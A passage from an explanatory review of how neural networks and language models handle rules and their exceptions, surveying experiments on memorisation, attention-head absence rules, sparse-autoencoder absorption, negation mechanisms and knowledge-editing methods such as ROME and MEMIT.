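If the networks had stored each example separately, nothing would have led them to give the regular answer for an irregular pair. The early mistakes therefore suggest that they learned a default, and the order of learning fits Saxe and colleagues' prediction that networks learn the stronger pattern first. Once a network had learned the exceptions, it might still have computed the regular answer and then cancelled it, or it might have recognised the pair as a single unit and never applied the rule. Accuracy during training can't distinguish between these possibilities,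 because both produce the irregular answer.

A network can also have trouble learning which cases a rule covers. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) trained BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on invented facts. In one experiment, half of the relations were symmetric, like marriage: if A is married to B, B is married to A. The other half linked random pairs, and BERT treated almost all of these pairs as symmetric too. The researchers point out that the training data partly explains this error, since nothing in it ruled out symmetry. But when they added relations with clearly non-symmetric facts, BERT recognised only 15 percent of the test facts about these relations as non-symmetric.

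### Competing for space

A network can also fail to learn an exception because it has too few units. In the simple networks of the earlier theory, each mode needs its own unit in the layer between the two tables. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* notes that a network with too few of these units learns only the strongest modes. With a single unit, the network in the penguin example would learn the general pattern but never correct its prediction that the penguin flies, however long it trained.

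Kassner and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, shrunk to a single layer so that it couldn't memorise all its training text. They divided invented entities into groups of 250 and gave each group typical properties, much as primates typically eat fruit. They also added facts that broke the group's pattern, which they called exceptions. When each fact appeared once, the model learned the typical facts perfectly but only about 80 percent of the exceptions. When each exception appeared ten times, the model learned all of them, but its accuracy on the typical facts fell to about 90 percent.

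A typical fact takes up little of the network's capacity because the pattern that covers it also covers many other entities in the group. An exception doesn't fit that pattern, so the network has to use some capacity for that fact alone. Repeating the exceptions increases the training pressure to store them, since getting them wrong now adds ten times as much to the network's total error. A network that is already full has to take that capacity from other facts, and in this case it learned some of the typical facts less well.

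However, most of these "exceptions" would not count as exceptions to an inherited property. The paper's examples, that some primates eat tubers and that penguins can dive, are unusual additional facts that don't block any inherited property. The experiment therefore shows that unusual facts are harder to store than typical ones, and it fits an account in which a model holds a general pattern along with separately stored facts. It doesn't test whether one of those facts can override the pattern. The experiment also measures accuracy on facts the model saw in training, so it tests memory rather than whether new members inherit a property.

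### When can one network hold both a rule and unrelated facts?

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically when the two stop competing. Each example in their model is a long list of random numbers, x, with a label of +1 or −1. For a share 1 − ε of the examples, the label follows a rule:

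label = sign(w⋆ · x)

The rule multiplies each number in x by a fixed weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. The remaining fraction ε of examples are "facts", whose labels come from a coin toss. The learner isn't told which examples are facts. It has to apply the rule to new examples and reproduce the label of every fact it has seen.

A coin toss agrees with the rule half the time, so only half of the facts are exceptions to it. A learner that knew only the rule would get those exceptions wrong, giving it an error rate of 50 percent on the facts.

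A linear learner, which can only add up weighted inputs, cannot avoid a trade-off between learning the rule and memorising the facts. It has a single set of weights, and moving them to fit the facts moves them away from the rule. Farné and colleagues compared it with kernel regression, which predicts from all the training examples, weighting each by its similarity to the new example. For the kernels they studied, the prediction has a linear part of strength μ₁, which can learn the rule, and a nonlinear part of strength μ⋆, which can store facts. Any kernel with some nonlinear part can memorise all the facts, but it may learn the rule less well as a result.

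For kernel regression that minimises squared error, they found a balance at which the learner doesn't have to give up anything:

μ₁ / μ⋆ = 1 / √( π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 )

With this ratio, the learner reproduces every fact and applies the rule as accurately as any kernel of this type can. If 10 percent of the examples are facts, the linear part and the other part should be about equally strong. If 20 percent are, the linear part should be about 0.83 times as strong as the other, because there is more to memorise. If the linear part is too strong, the learner can apply the rule as well as possible only by getting some facts wrong, and if it is too weak, the learner reproduces every fact but applies the rule less accurately. With the hinge loss, another common measure of error, no setting is best for both memorising the facts and learning the rule, although some come close.

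In one setting, 10 percent of the examples were facts, and there were two rule-following examples for each number in x. The best learner of this type misapplied the rule to 21 percent of new cases. Even an ideal statistical method would have gotten 20 percent wrong, so most of the difficulty came from having too little data.

The nonlinear part works somewhat like an override. When the learner is given a stored exception again, its linear part still favours the rule's answer, and the nonlinear part has to outweigh it. On a new, unrelated example, the nonlinear part contributes almost nothing. The learner does all this by comparing examples for similarity, so a similarity-based mechanism can behave as if it had a rule and a list of exceptions. This makes the three accounts harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. The model also has only one label per example, so it can't be used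 to test whether an override would cancel one inherited property, such as flight, without affecting another, such as feathers.

Farné and colleagues then tried networks that learn their own features from images. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. They trained each network, froze everything except its final step, and chose the version of that step that best recognised new cats and dogs. In a four-layer network, that version also gave every car its assigned label. A two-layer network mislabelled some of the cars, and a network with random, untrained features mislabelled a substantial share. They don't claim that the extra layers alone made the difference. The result is encouraging for models that need to learn both rules and facts, but the cars aren't exceptions to the rule about cats and dogs. A closer test would label a few of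 the cats as dogs.

### Learning from a form that never appears

In most of these experiments, the training text stated the exceptions, but speakers of a language often have to infer them from what they don't hear. English speakers accept "the meeting lasted one hour" but reject "one hour was lasted by the meeting". Rarity alone can't explain the rejection, because they accept "the editor was defenestrated by the writer", which they have probably never heard either.

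Leong and Linzen (2023), in *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, tested whether a language model could learn such restrictions from about as much text as a person encounters while growing up. They trained a small GPT-2 model on 100 million words. For each of 28 verbs, they measured how much worse the passive sentence was than the active one, both in the model's scores and in people's ratings. The two measures correlated well (0.71), and in both, "last", "cost" and "resemble" were unusually bad in the passive compared with verbs of similar meaning.

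The verb "last" appeared 5,666 times in the active in the training text and four times in what software identified as the passive, and at least one of those four was a typo. A model might use this imbalance as evidence against the passive. But across all the verbs, the ratio of active to passive uses correlated only weakly (0.21) with how strongly the model disfavored the passive.

Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, tested whether the imbalance has any effect by changing the training text. The verb "drop" often appears in the passive. They deleted most of those sentences to make "drop" as rare in the passive, relative to the active, as "last", and then trained new models from scratch. They did this for 12 pairs of verbs. Each time, the models rated the altered verb as less acceptable in the passive, while their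 ratings of other verbs didn't change significantly. But in 11 of the 12 pairs, the altered verb remained more acceptable in the passive than the verb whose frequency it had been matched to.

Meaning accounts for some of the remaining difference. The passive suits verbs that describe an effect on an object, as "drop" does in "drop a cup" but "last" doesn't in "last an hour." Leong and Linzen tested this by putting verbs such as "last" into active sentences written for ordinary verbs, and by adding an invented verb that never appeared in the passive. They found that frequency and meaning had separate effects, but together didn't explain the whole difference.

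These results favour a mixture of the three accounts. Deleting sentences about one verb affected only that verb, as we would expect if the models kept separate information about each. The effect of meaning looks more like similarity, because the models treat a verb like others that appear in similar contexts. A general default would explain why the models still largely accepted "drop" in the passive after losing almost all the examples, but so would the similarity of "drop" to verbs such as "push" and "carry". The models match people less closely on a wider range of verbs. Their correlation with an older set of ratings covering 475 verbs was only 0.42, although the people in that study also agreed less with one another.

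## What inside the network can cancel a default?

A network that has learned an exception may still compute the regular answer before giving the irregular one. *Reason to Rote* (2025) gives some evidence for this. Language models learned four-digit addition, or two-step reasoning about relations, from data that included some wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers, but still computed the intermediate results of the correct method when giving them. Interfering with this reasoning also made the models worse at recalling the wrong answers.

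Damage to the general method also affected the wrong answers, which suggests that the models had not stored each one separately. The study found no distinct override either. In the addition task, existing patterns of neuron activity had shifted slightly to fit the wrong sums, so there may be no separate part that a researcher could remove to get the right sum back. A model may also handle wrong sums differently from a penguin's flightlessness, because wrong sums are arbitrary, whereas flightlessness fits with much else that the model learns about penguins.

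A removable override would need some part of the network to make an answer less likely while other parts make it more likely. Both the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each transformer layer could do this. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, while the MLP processes the activation at each token separately.

### How an attention head can reverse an answer

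For the token that the model is processing, an attention head gives every token so far a share of attention. If sᵢ is the attention score of token i, its share is

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head then adds up information from the tokens, weighted by their shares. The shares sum to 1, so when one token's share rises, the combined share of the others falls.

To see what information a head carries, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a long list:

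x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is called a feature, and its weight f measures how active the feature is. Most weights are zero for any one activation. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "Canadian city".

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used these features to rewrite a head's computation as rules. A promoting rule might be "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", where the dots stand for any words in between. An absence rule has the opposite effect, as in "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English", since most people in Montreal speak French. Both kinds of rule come from two scores:

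attention score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

value score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here q is a feature of the current token ("speaks"), k is a feature of an earlier token ("Canadian city"), u is the direction of an output feature ("English"), and the Ws are the head's tables of weights. The attention score measures how strongly q draws attention to tokens that have k. The value score measures how much attending to k raises or lowers the output feature. If both scores are high, the head has a promoting rule. If the attention score is high but the value score is negative, it has an absence rule.

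Some invented numbers show how the two rules interact. Suppose that "Canadian city" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1. The token "Montreal" has this feature too, but also a feature of its own, with an attention score of 2 and a value score of −1.5. The scores of features on the same token add up, so "Montreal" gets 4 for attention and −0.5 for value. We can treat the rest of the text as one word that scores 0 on both. Multiplying each token's share of attention by its value score, and adding up the results, gives the total for "English":

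| Cities mentioned before "speaks" | Attention to Toronto | Attention to Montreal | Total for "English" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.88 | – | 0.88 |
| Montreal | – | 0.98 | −0.49 |
| Toronto and Montreal | 0.12 | 0.87 | −0.32 |

An output feature can't be less than zero, so a negative total turns it off. In the last row, Toronto still supports "English" as strongly as before, but most of the attention that went to Toronto now goes to Montreal.

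The second row is a small example of a default and an override. Montreal still has the "Canadian city" feature, which favours "English", but Montreal's own feature outweighs it. If we removed Montreal's own feature, the total would return to 0.88. The override can also be selective, because a feature has a different value score for each output. Montreal's own feature could have a value score of 0 for an output such as "dollars", and Montreal would then inherit "dollars" from "Canadian city".

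Taking attention away is much less selective. Suppose a word appears alongside Toronto with an attention score of 4 and a value score of 0 for every output. Toronto's share of attention falls from 0.88 to 0.12, which weakens everything the head was carrying from Toronto, including "dollars". An exception that worked only this way would also block other inherited properties, unless other heads carried them.

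### How common are absence rules?

The Montreal rule only illustrates the form, and Friedman and colleagues don't report finding it in a model. One of the absence rules they did find, in GPT-2 small (2019), concerns web addresses. A feature in the first layer responds to "com" when "://" appeared earlier, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. "Twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) but a value score of almost zero (−0.007 against 0.119), so it must suppress the feature mainly by taking attention from "://" rather than by lowering the feature's activation directly.

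To count such cases, the researchers took the strongest promoting rule for each output feature and looked for a "distractor", an input feature that attracts more attention and has a negative value score. The paper gives three figures for how often they found one. In the abstract, it is over a fourth of first-layer features. In the introduction, it is over a third of features with promoting rules, apparently also in the first layer. In the results section, it is "the majority", with no layer named. These figures are compatible because a share above a third is also above a fourth, and absence rules become more common in later layers.

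All three figures probably overstate how often absence rules matter. A distractor counts even if its value score is barely below zero, and with 24,576 input features to search, some would qualify by chance. In ordinary text, only 5 to 25 percent of the examples that matched a promoting rule also contained its distractor. Those that did activated the output feature less strongly on average. In the first layer, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text, and the output feature weakened further with each copy. Any added word takes some attention, though, so a comparison with neutral words would make this result more convincing.

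The evidence also concerns features inside the model, not the words it predicts. A Twitter address is still a web address, and another feature may respond to it instead. Friedman and colleagues therefore show that a common component of language models can cancel a response, but not that GPT-2 uses it for exceptions to inherited properties. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention in a similar way within diagrams of how features influence one another on a particular prompt. That approach would suit a question about penguins.

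### When the measuring tool creates the exception

A feature that stays off where we expect it to be on may reflect the sparse autoencoder more than the model. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that features for a general property often fail to activate on particular cases because more specific features have absorbed the property.

This happens because training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations accurately with as few active features as possible. Suppose the activation for "short" contains one direction for the word itself and another for "starts with S". Because "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can build the "starts with S" direction into its "short" feature and leave the general "starts with S" feature off. The reconstruction is just as accurate as it would be with a separate feature for each direction, but it needs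 one active feature instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues first reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that the second feature occurred only alongside the first, and the autoencoder's version of the first feature stopped responding whenever the second was present.

They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One autoencoder feature, number 6510, responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", was active instead. It pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Turning off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After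 the researchers removed just the "starts with S" part of the feature, turning it off no longer had this effect.

The model therefore did represent "short" as starting with S, and the apparent exception came from the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and it was more common in those that had more features or used fewer of them at a time.

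The same thing could easily happen with penguins. Every penguin is a bird, so an autoencoder could build the "bird" direction into a "penguin" feature and leave the separate "bird" feature inactive. A researcher might then conclude that the model doesn't treat penguins as birds, or that it has blocked the properties they would inherit. To check, the researcher could train a probe for "bird" on the original activations, or add up how much all the active features contribute to the "bird" direction. If the direction is still there, the inactive "bird" feature is not a sign of an exception.

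Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when an autoencoder should use a single shared direction for a family of concepts, such as fruit, instead of separate ones for apples, bananas and pears. In their model, each concept is a shared direction v plus a distinctive part of size α:

uᵢ = v + α rᵢ

Suppose that k of these concepts are present in one activation and each active feature costs λ. Using a feature for each concept reconstructs the activation perfectly and costs λk. Using only the shared feature costs λ, plus an error of α²k from losing the distinctive parts. The shared feature is at least as cheap when

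λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

If α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.31 for five. For a single concept, the shared feature is never better, because it brings no benefit and still loses the distinctive part.

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but it is nearly the reverse of what happened to "short", where a specific feature took over from a general one. Here a general feature replaces specific ones. They say in their appendix that the formula does not predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found. The first effect can lead a researcher to see an exception that isn't in the model. The second could hide a real one, because an autoencoder with only a "bird" feature would lose whatever marks penguins as flightless.

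The evidence for the formula is mixed outside artificial data. On simulated activations, the predicted thresholds were within about 5 percent of those observed, but this test compared the same two quantities as the formula, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Autoencoders trained on simulated data came close to the predictions in 12 of 16 settings. For Pythia 160M, the researchers predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower on their preregistered measure but found +0.41. They traced this to an effect of family size and settled on a new measure before testing it on new families of words. The correlations were then −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, both in the predicted direction. However, pushing the model's activations along the shared direction had the same effect on its output as pushing them along a specific one, so the experiment didn't separate the influence of the category from that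 of its members.

### GPT-2's "exception handler"

An MLP could also cancel a default. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes an "exception handler" in the final MLP of GPT-2 small. Balogh's use of the term is closer to its meaning in programming, code that runs when normal processing fails, than to a mechanism that would cancel the default that birds fly for a penguin.

Balogh picked out 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Seven "consensus" neurons are active when the text follows ordinary patterns. The other 20 form the exception handler. They tend to be active together on about 11 percent of tokens, typically word fragments, where the model's next-token prediction is very uncertain. Five of the 20 push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in", ten mostly suppress wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries such as the end of a paragraph.

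The layer helps most when few consensus neurons are active. It raised the probability of the actual next token by 0.187 on average when none of the seven were active, and lowered it by 0.020 when all of them were. Turning off all 20 neurons in the exception handler raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.1 percent. Turning off only the neuron that best indicates whether the handler is active changed perplexity by less than 0.1 percent, so that neuron doesn't control the handler.

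None of this concerns exceptions to a generalisation. The handler responds to tokens that are hard to predict, whether or not they refer to an unusual member of a category, and a sentence about penguins can be easy to predict. The ten suppressing neurons might help lower "fly" after "penguins can't", but Balogh didn't test this. The final layer seems an unlikely place to store the exception. On 160 factual prompts, its residual neurons put the right answer among their top ten candidates only 18 times, so the layer probably adjusts predictions that rely on facts retrieved earlier.

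### Overriding an answer in the prompt

Three studies from 2026 changed the activations of models that had to avoid a familiar or tempting answer. None concerns inherited properties, but they show what cancelling an answer can involve.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces the development of an attention head that lowers the score of a name repeated in the text. During training, the models did worse than chance for a period, and the head's suppression became strong around the time they recovered. This resembles the order in which the networks trained on string-editing instructions learned a rule and then its exceptions. After training, replacing the head's output with its average weakened the preference for the right answer, measured as a difference between logits (the scores that a model converts into probabilities). The difference fell from 3.8 to 1.1 in a model with 160 million parameters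 and from 3.2 to 1.6 in one with a billion. The smaller model still chose correctly 78 percent of the time and the larger one 99 percent, so other parts of the network must also favour the right answer.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave familiar words new meanings. For example, a prompt might define "doctor" as "forest" and then ask for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the word's usual meaning favours "hospital". Wang measured how strongly a model preferred "forest" to "hospital" and compared this with its preference when the prompt instead defined a more neutral word, such as "class", as "forest". In all 11 models, the familiar meaning weakened the preference for the right answer on average. For three of the four kinds of redefinition, the effect was larger when the model's ordinary preference for the familiar answer was stronger.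 The usual meaning therefore still affected the result after the prompt had overridden it, as we would expect if a default remained active alongside an override.

Wang then tried to undo the interference in five small models by copying in activations from the neutral prompts. These tests used opposites, such as defining "small" as "big". Copying the activations for the defined word, its new meaning and the later question word restored 92 to 106 percent of the lost preference. When the activation for the new meaning came from a different example, less of the preference returned. The score of the familiar answer still fell, but so did the score of the right answer. Lowering the score of the default answer is therefore not enough, because the model also needs support for the replacement. For penguins, cancelling "flies" might leave a model with no conclusion about flight, and something else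 would have to supply "does not fly".

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest models for which such a mechanism has been described in detail. The researchers inserted "not" into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", so that any city except Madrid would be a correct answer. Models repeated their original answer on 37 to 71 percent of the questions they had first answered correctly, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on about 40 percent and GPT-5.6 Luna on 52 percent. Because the questions are odd, a model might sometimes treat "not" as a typing mistake, but models were also more likely to repeat answers they were confident about.

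The researchers studied the cause in four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, by examining cases where "not" did change the answer. They found three effects:

- Some attention heads drew less on the word that leads to the original answer, such as "Spain". In one head, that word's share of attention fell from 36 to 9 percent.
- Other heads drew more on words that indicate the type of answer, such as "the capital of".
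- Some MLP neurons promoted a particular alternative, such as Paris, and tended to favour similar alternatives whatever the original answer was.

Distributed alignment search also showed that "not" mostly preserved information about the type of answer but changed which answer of that type the model preferred. This is somewhat like denying that penguins fly while still treating them as birds.

The same changes were weaker when a model wrongly repeated its answer. In the head just mentioned, the share of attention fell only to 17 percent. Removing what the selected heads drew from the word, which weakens the route to the default answer, changed only 5 percent of the wrong answers. Doubling the change in the selected neurons, which promote an alternative, changed 41 percent. Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma to make larger corrections when its original answer was more confident. On kinds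 of questions it hadn't been trained on, the share of answers that changed rose from 47 to 85 percent.

In these models, an override has to outweigh the default and can fail when the default is strong, whereas in Reiter's logic a default is either blocked or not. If exceptions to inherited properties work the same way, models should make more mistakes about exceptions to strong generalisations than to weak ones, even when the prompt states both exceptions equally clearly.

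A model might also handle exceptions it learned in training with some of the same components it uses to process the word "not". Yoon and colleagues found that "not" shifts the activation at the end of the prompt in a similar direction across different questions, and that subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 49 percent of cases. A researcher could subtract the same direction while a model answers whether penguins fly. If the model then answered that they do, it would be using part of its negation mechanism to cancel the default that birds fly. If the answer didn't change, the model might cancel the default in some other way, or it might have stored the answer about penguins directly.

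## Does an edit to a category or an exception spread correctly?

Editing a model to classify pitbulls as cats can test whether it infers that they bark from the fact that they are dogs. If it does, the edit should change the properties that distinguish cats from dogs and leave the shared ones alone. If the model stores each fact about pitbulls separately, the edited model should still output that pitbulls bark. Researchers mostly edit models to correct outdated facts without retraining, but their tests of how far an edit spreads also provide evidence about how a model organises its knowledge.

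### Editing the weights or the prompt

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is one of the most widely tested ways to edit weights. It treats a table of weights, W, in one of the model's MLPs as a memory. When the model reads "pitbull", the MLP computes a list of numbers, k, called a key. The table turns this key into another list, Wk, which carries information about pitbulls. ROME searches for a replacement list, v\*, that makes the model complete "A pitbull is a type of" with "cat". It then changes the table so that k produces v\*:

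W_new = W + (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C summarises the keys that the layer computes on ordinary text, and including it limits the side effects on them. For any other key k′, the output moves by (v\* − Wk) times

kᵀC⁻¹k′ / kᵀC⁻¹k

The edit therefore affects poodles only to the extent that their key resembles the pitbull's. But most questions about pitbulls produce nearly the same key, so the edit can also disturb the model's answers about pitbulls' legs.

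MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a more targeted one. Fine-tuning continues training on the new sentence.

A prompt edit puts a sentence such as "Imagine that a pitbull was a kind of cat" before the question, without changing the model's weights. That sentence has to override what the model learned in training. Like the questions about torvies, a prompt edit tests reasoning from stated information more than how stored knowledge is organised.

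### Turning a pitbull into a cat

For *TAXI*, researchers made 976 category changes to Llama-2 7B, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. They gave the model only the new category and then asked multiple-choice questions about properties. They used three main measures:

- *Edit success* is the share of edits after which the model picks the new category, for example "cat" for the pitbull.
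- *Consistency* is the share of right answers about properties that the new category has and the old one lacks, or P(cat) \ P(dog). Meowing would belong here.
- *Invariance* is the share of right answers about properties that both categories have, or P(cat) ∩ P(dog), such as having four legs.

Guessing would score about 0.25 on the property questions.

| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt edit | People |
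|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Invariance | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new category almost perfectly, but the model's consistency was no better than chance. We would expect this if the model had stored the category as a separate fact. ROME did better, and its consistency score of 0.43 includes the 22 percent of edits that failed. If those edits left the model's answers unchanged, consistency among the successful edits was about 0.51.

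The prompt edit also raised invariance from 0.78 to 0.91, although the right answers to those questions hadn't changed. Being told that a pitbull is a cat may have given the model a second reason to answer that a pitbull has four legs, which would mean that the model was using the new category.

The 19 people in the study also had to imagine that each subject belonged to a new category, so the prompt edit is the fairest comparison with them. They were nearly twice as consistent as the model was with that edit. Some of that difference may come from gaps in the model's knowledge, because it got 22 percent of the questions about shared properties wrong even before the edit.

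### Does changing one fact damage others?

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) had already tested edits to single facts. They avoided some of *TAXI*'s difficulties by scoring only successful edits and only questions that relied on facts the model could already produce.

The RippleEdits benchmark has six criteria, including logical generalisation and relation specificity. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, logical generalisation requires that Prince is also the brother's sibling. Relation specificity requires that unrelated facts stay the same, such as who Prince's mother is. After ROME edits, GPT-2 met the logical generalisation requirement 27 percent of the time and the relation specificity requirement 38 percent of the time.

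The figure for unrelated facts is more worrying for a test of exceptions. If an edit meant to change only whether penguins fly also makes most of the model's other answers about penguins wrong, we can't tell whether the model's own override of the inherited property would have affected only flight. Prompt edits do less damage. After edits about well-known subjects, LLaMA still answered questions about unrelated facts correctly 78 percent of the time with a prompt edit and 21 percent with ROME.

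Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. Only 20 to 27 percent were the answer the model gave before the edit. In the rest, the model avoided answering or gave a new wrong answer. If ROME had changed only one separately stored fact, old answers should have been much more common. However, the sample probably included questions about facts that the edit shouldn't change. The old answers to those questions were correct, so they couldn't appear among the errors.

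### Changing what a category means

*TAXI* moves a member to another category, whereas Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, changed the definition of the category. They replaced the definitions of 452 categories with those of other categories, then tested whether the model still assigned known members to them. For example, if "publisher" no longer means a company that prints and distributes books, Victoria University Press should no longer be a publisher. Their "instance change" score measures how many members the model no longer assigns to the category.

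With ROME, LLaMA-2 7B Chat reproduced the new definitions with about 92 percent accuracy but dropped only about a third of the old members. With fine-tuning instead, it reproduced the definitions perfectly but dropped fewer than 1 percent of the old members. The highest instance-change score for any model and method was 36 percent.

*RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models counted members of the category that supplied the new definition as members of the edited category. Some of its scores are inflated, because a model that answers yes to everything gets full marks for accepting new members. After a prompt edit, Mistral 7B accepted 94 percent of the new members but still accepted more than 99 percent of the old ones.

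Comparing the acceptance rates for old and new members avoids this problem. After ROME edits that used the definition of a related category, LLaMA-2 7B accepted 59 percent of the old members and 19 percent of the new ones. In this setting, no weight edit made any of the four models accept new members more often than old ones. Niu and colleagues' own method, which looks up the new definition and adds it to the prompt, did so for three of the four.

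### Changing a general rule

Newer studies edit a rule and check whether the model applies it to particular cases. In *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an edit might change the penalty for driving with a breath-alcohol level between 0.20 and 0.80 percent, and a test question might then describe a driver at 0.56 percent. The study also tests whether the model applies what it has learned about a class of medicines to individual medicines in that class. After 100 edits with a method called GRACE, LLaMA-2 7B reproduced 94 percent of the new rules but applied them correctly in only 2.2 percent of cases. Another method, ROME, did poorly even at reproducing the rules, probably because damage to the model builds up over many edits.

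In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited 200 rules from mathematics and physics. One edit changes the geometric mean of a and b from √(ab) to √(a + b), so the geometric mean of 16 and 9 should become 5. To find where the models handle such rules, they scrambled the rule's name in the input and restored one layer's activations at a time. Restoring early layers helped most with recovering formulas and verbal descriptions, while restoring middle layers helped most with worked examples.

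Editing both groups of layers in Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of numerical cases that followed the new rule from 37 percent with MEMIT to 64 percent. But the edit included a worked example as well as the formula, so the change didn't have to spread from the formula alone. The result fits a model that keeps a rule partly separate from its applications. The study provides no evidence about exceptions, because it left out rules with many conditions.

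### Is the edit at fault?

All these failures might come from crude editing rather than from how the model organises its knowledge. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this. An edit specifies the right answer to one prompt, but many different settings of the weights would produce that answer, and those settings can give different answers to any other prompt. The editing method determines which setting the model ends up with.

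When Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models about a different fact about the same subject, the models ranked the edited answer above the right one in 70 to 75 percent of cases. The models had apparently learned something like "whenever this subject comes up, give this answer". Ye and colleagues also found that ROME, MEMIT and many later methods use a learning rate so high that the new activations fall far outside the model's normal range. Lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.01 improved MEMIT more than a set of constraints that other researchers had designed for the same problem. *TAXI* ran ROME mostly with default settings, so the high learning rate may have lowered its scores too.

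Ye and colleagues then used an ordinary chat to ask edited models questions that required combining the edited fact with another one. After a ROME edit, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for factual accuracy, up from 6.4 before it. The same kinds of edit had seemed to work poorly when researchers asked models to complete a sentence.

This result weakens the case that models lack structure, but it doesn't show that their stored facts depend on one another. In 81 percent of its correct answers, the edited Qwen model worked through the steps in writing. A model that writes "pitbulls are cats, and cats meow" has derived a property from a category, but when it answers without writing out the steps, it could still rely on a stored fact that pitbulls bark. The study also tested chains of facts, not categories.

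Crude weight edits can't explain everything either, because the prompt edit in *TAXI* changed no weights and its consistency was still only 0.47. That result came from Llama-2 7B, an old, small model that had to answer without reasoning, so a current model might do much better. Slower, more ordinary training also leaves some traces of a category. *Latent Taxonomies* suggests that such traces explain why its models had trouble learning a new grouping of familiar names.

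### Should a reclassified pitbull stop barking?

Full inheritance may also be the wrong standard. Models pass properties down more readily to typical members, and a pitbull would be a very atypical cat. In *TAXI*, people chose the new category's properties 86 percent of the time, so the expected answers seem reasonable. But multiple-choice questions don't measure how confident people are in their answers, and they may have been less sure that a pitbull would meow than that a Siamese would.

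A further problem is that *TAXI* assumes an edited subject's old properties came only from its old category, which is what we want to find out. Anyone who knows pitbulls knows that they bark, whatever category they belong to. If that fact is attached to pitbulls specifically, it should override a default about cats, and the right answer is that a pitbull reclassified as a cat still barks. Similarly, people who learn that whales are mammals don't conclude that whales live on land.

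If specific facts about a subject interfere with its new category, edits should spread less well to familiar subjects, about which a model has learned more. The results weakly support this, since ROME's consistency was 0.40 for common subjects such as the Labrador and 0.45 for rarer ones such as the Pekingese.

Benchmarks can also treat a default as a strict rule. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) give the example of changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. They expect her husband's nationality to change too, because spouses typically share citizenship. But many couples don't, and if the model already stores the husband's nationality, there is good reason for it to stay the same. They report performance gaps of up to 24 percent between edited facts and their supposed consequences, but some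 of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable.

### Editing "birds fly"

A test of exceptions could start by changing "birds fly" to "birds do not fly" and asking about robins, penguins and bats. In a fresh copy of the model, the researcher would then change only "penguins do not fly" to "penguins fly" and ask about penguins' other properties. The three accounts of how a model might handle exceptions predict different results:

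| Edit, and what to check | Separate facts | Similarity | Default and override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds do not fly: robins | Still fly | Much less likely to fly | Do not fly |
| Birds do not fly: penguins | Do not fly | Do not fly | Do not fly |
| Birds do not fly: bats | Still fly | Somewhat less likely to fly | Still fly |
| Penguins fly: their feathers | No change | Slightly more certain | No change |
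| Penguins fly: emperor penguins | Still do not fly | Probably fly | Fly |
| Penguins fly: ostriches | Still do not fly | Slightly more likely to fly | Still do not fly |

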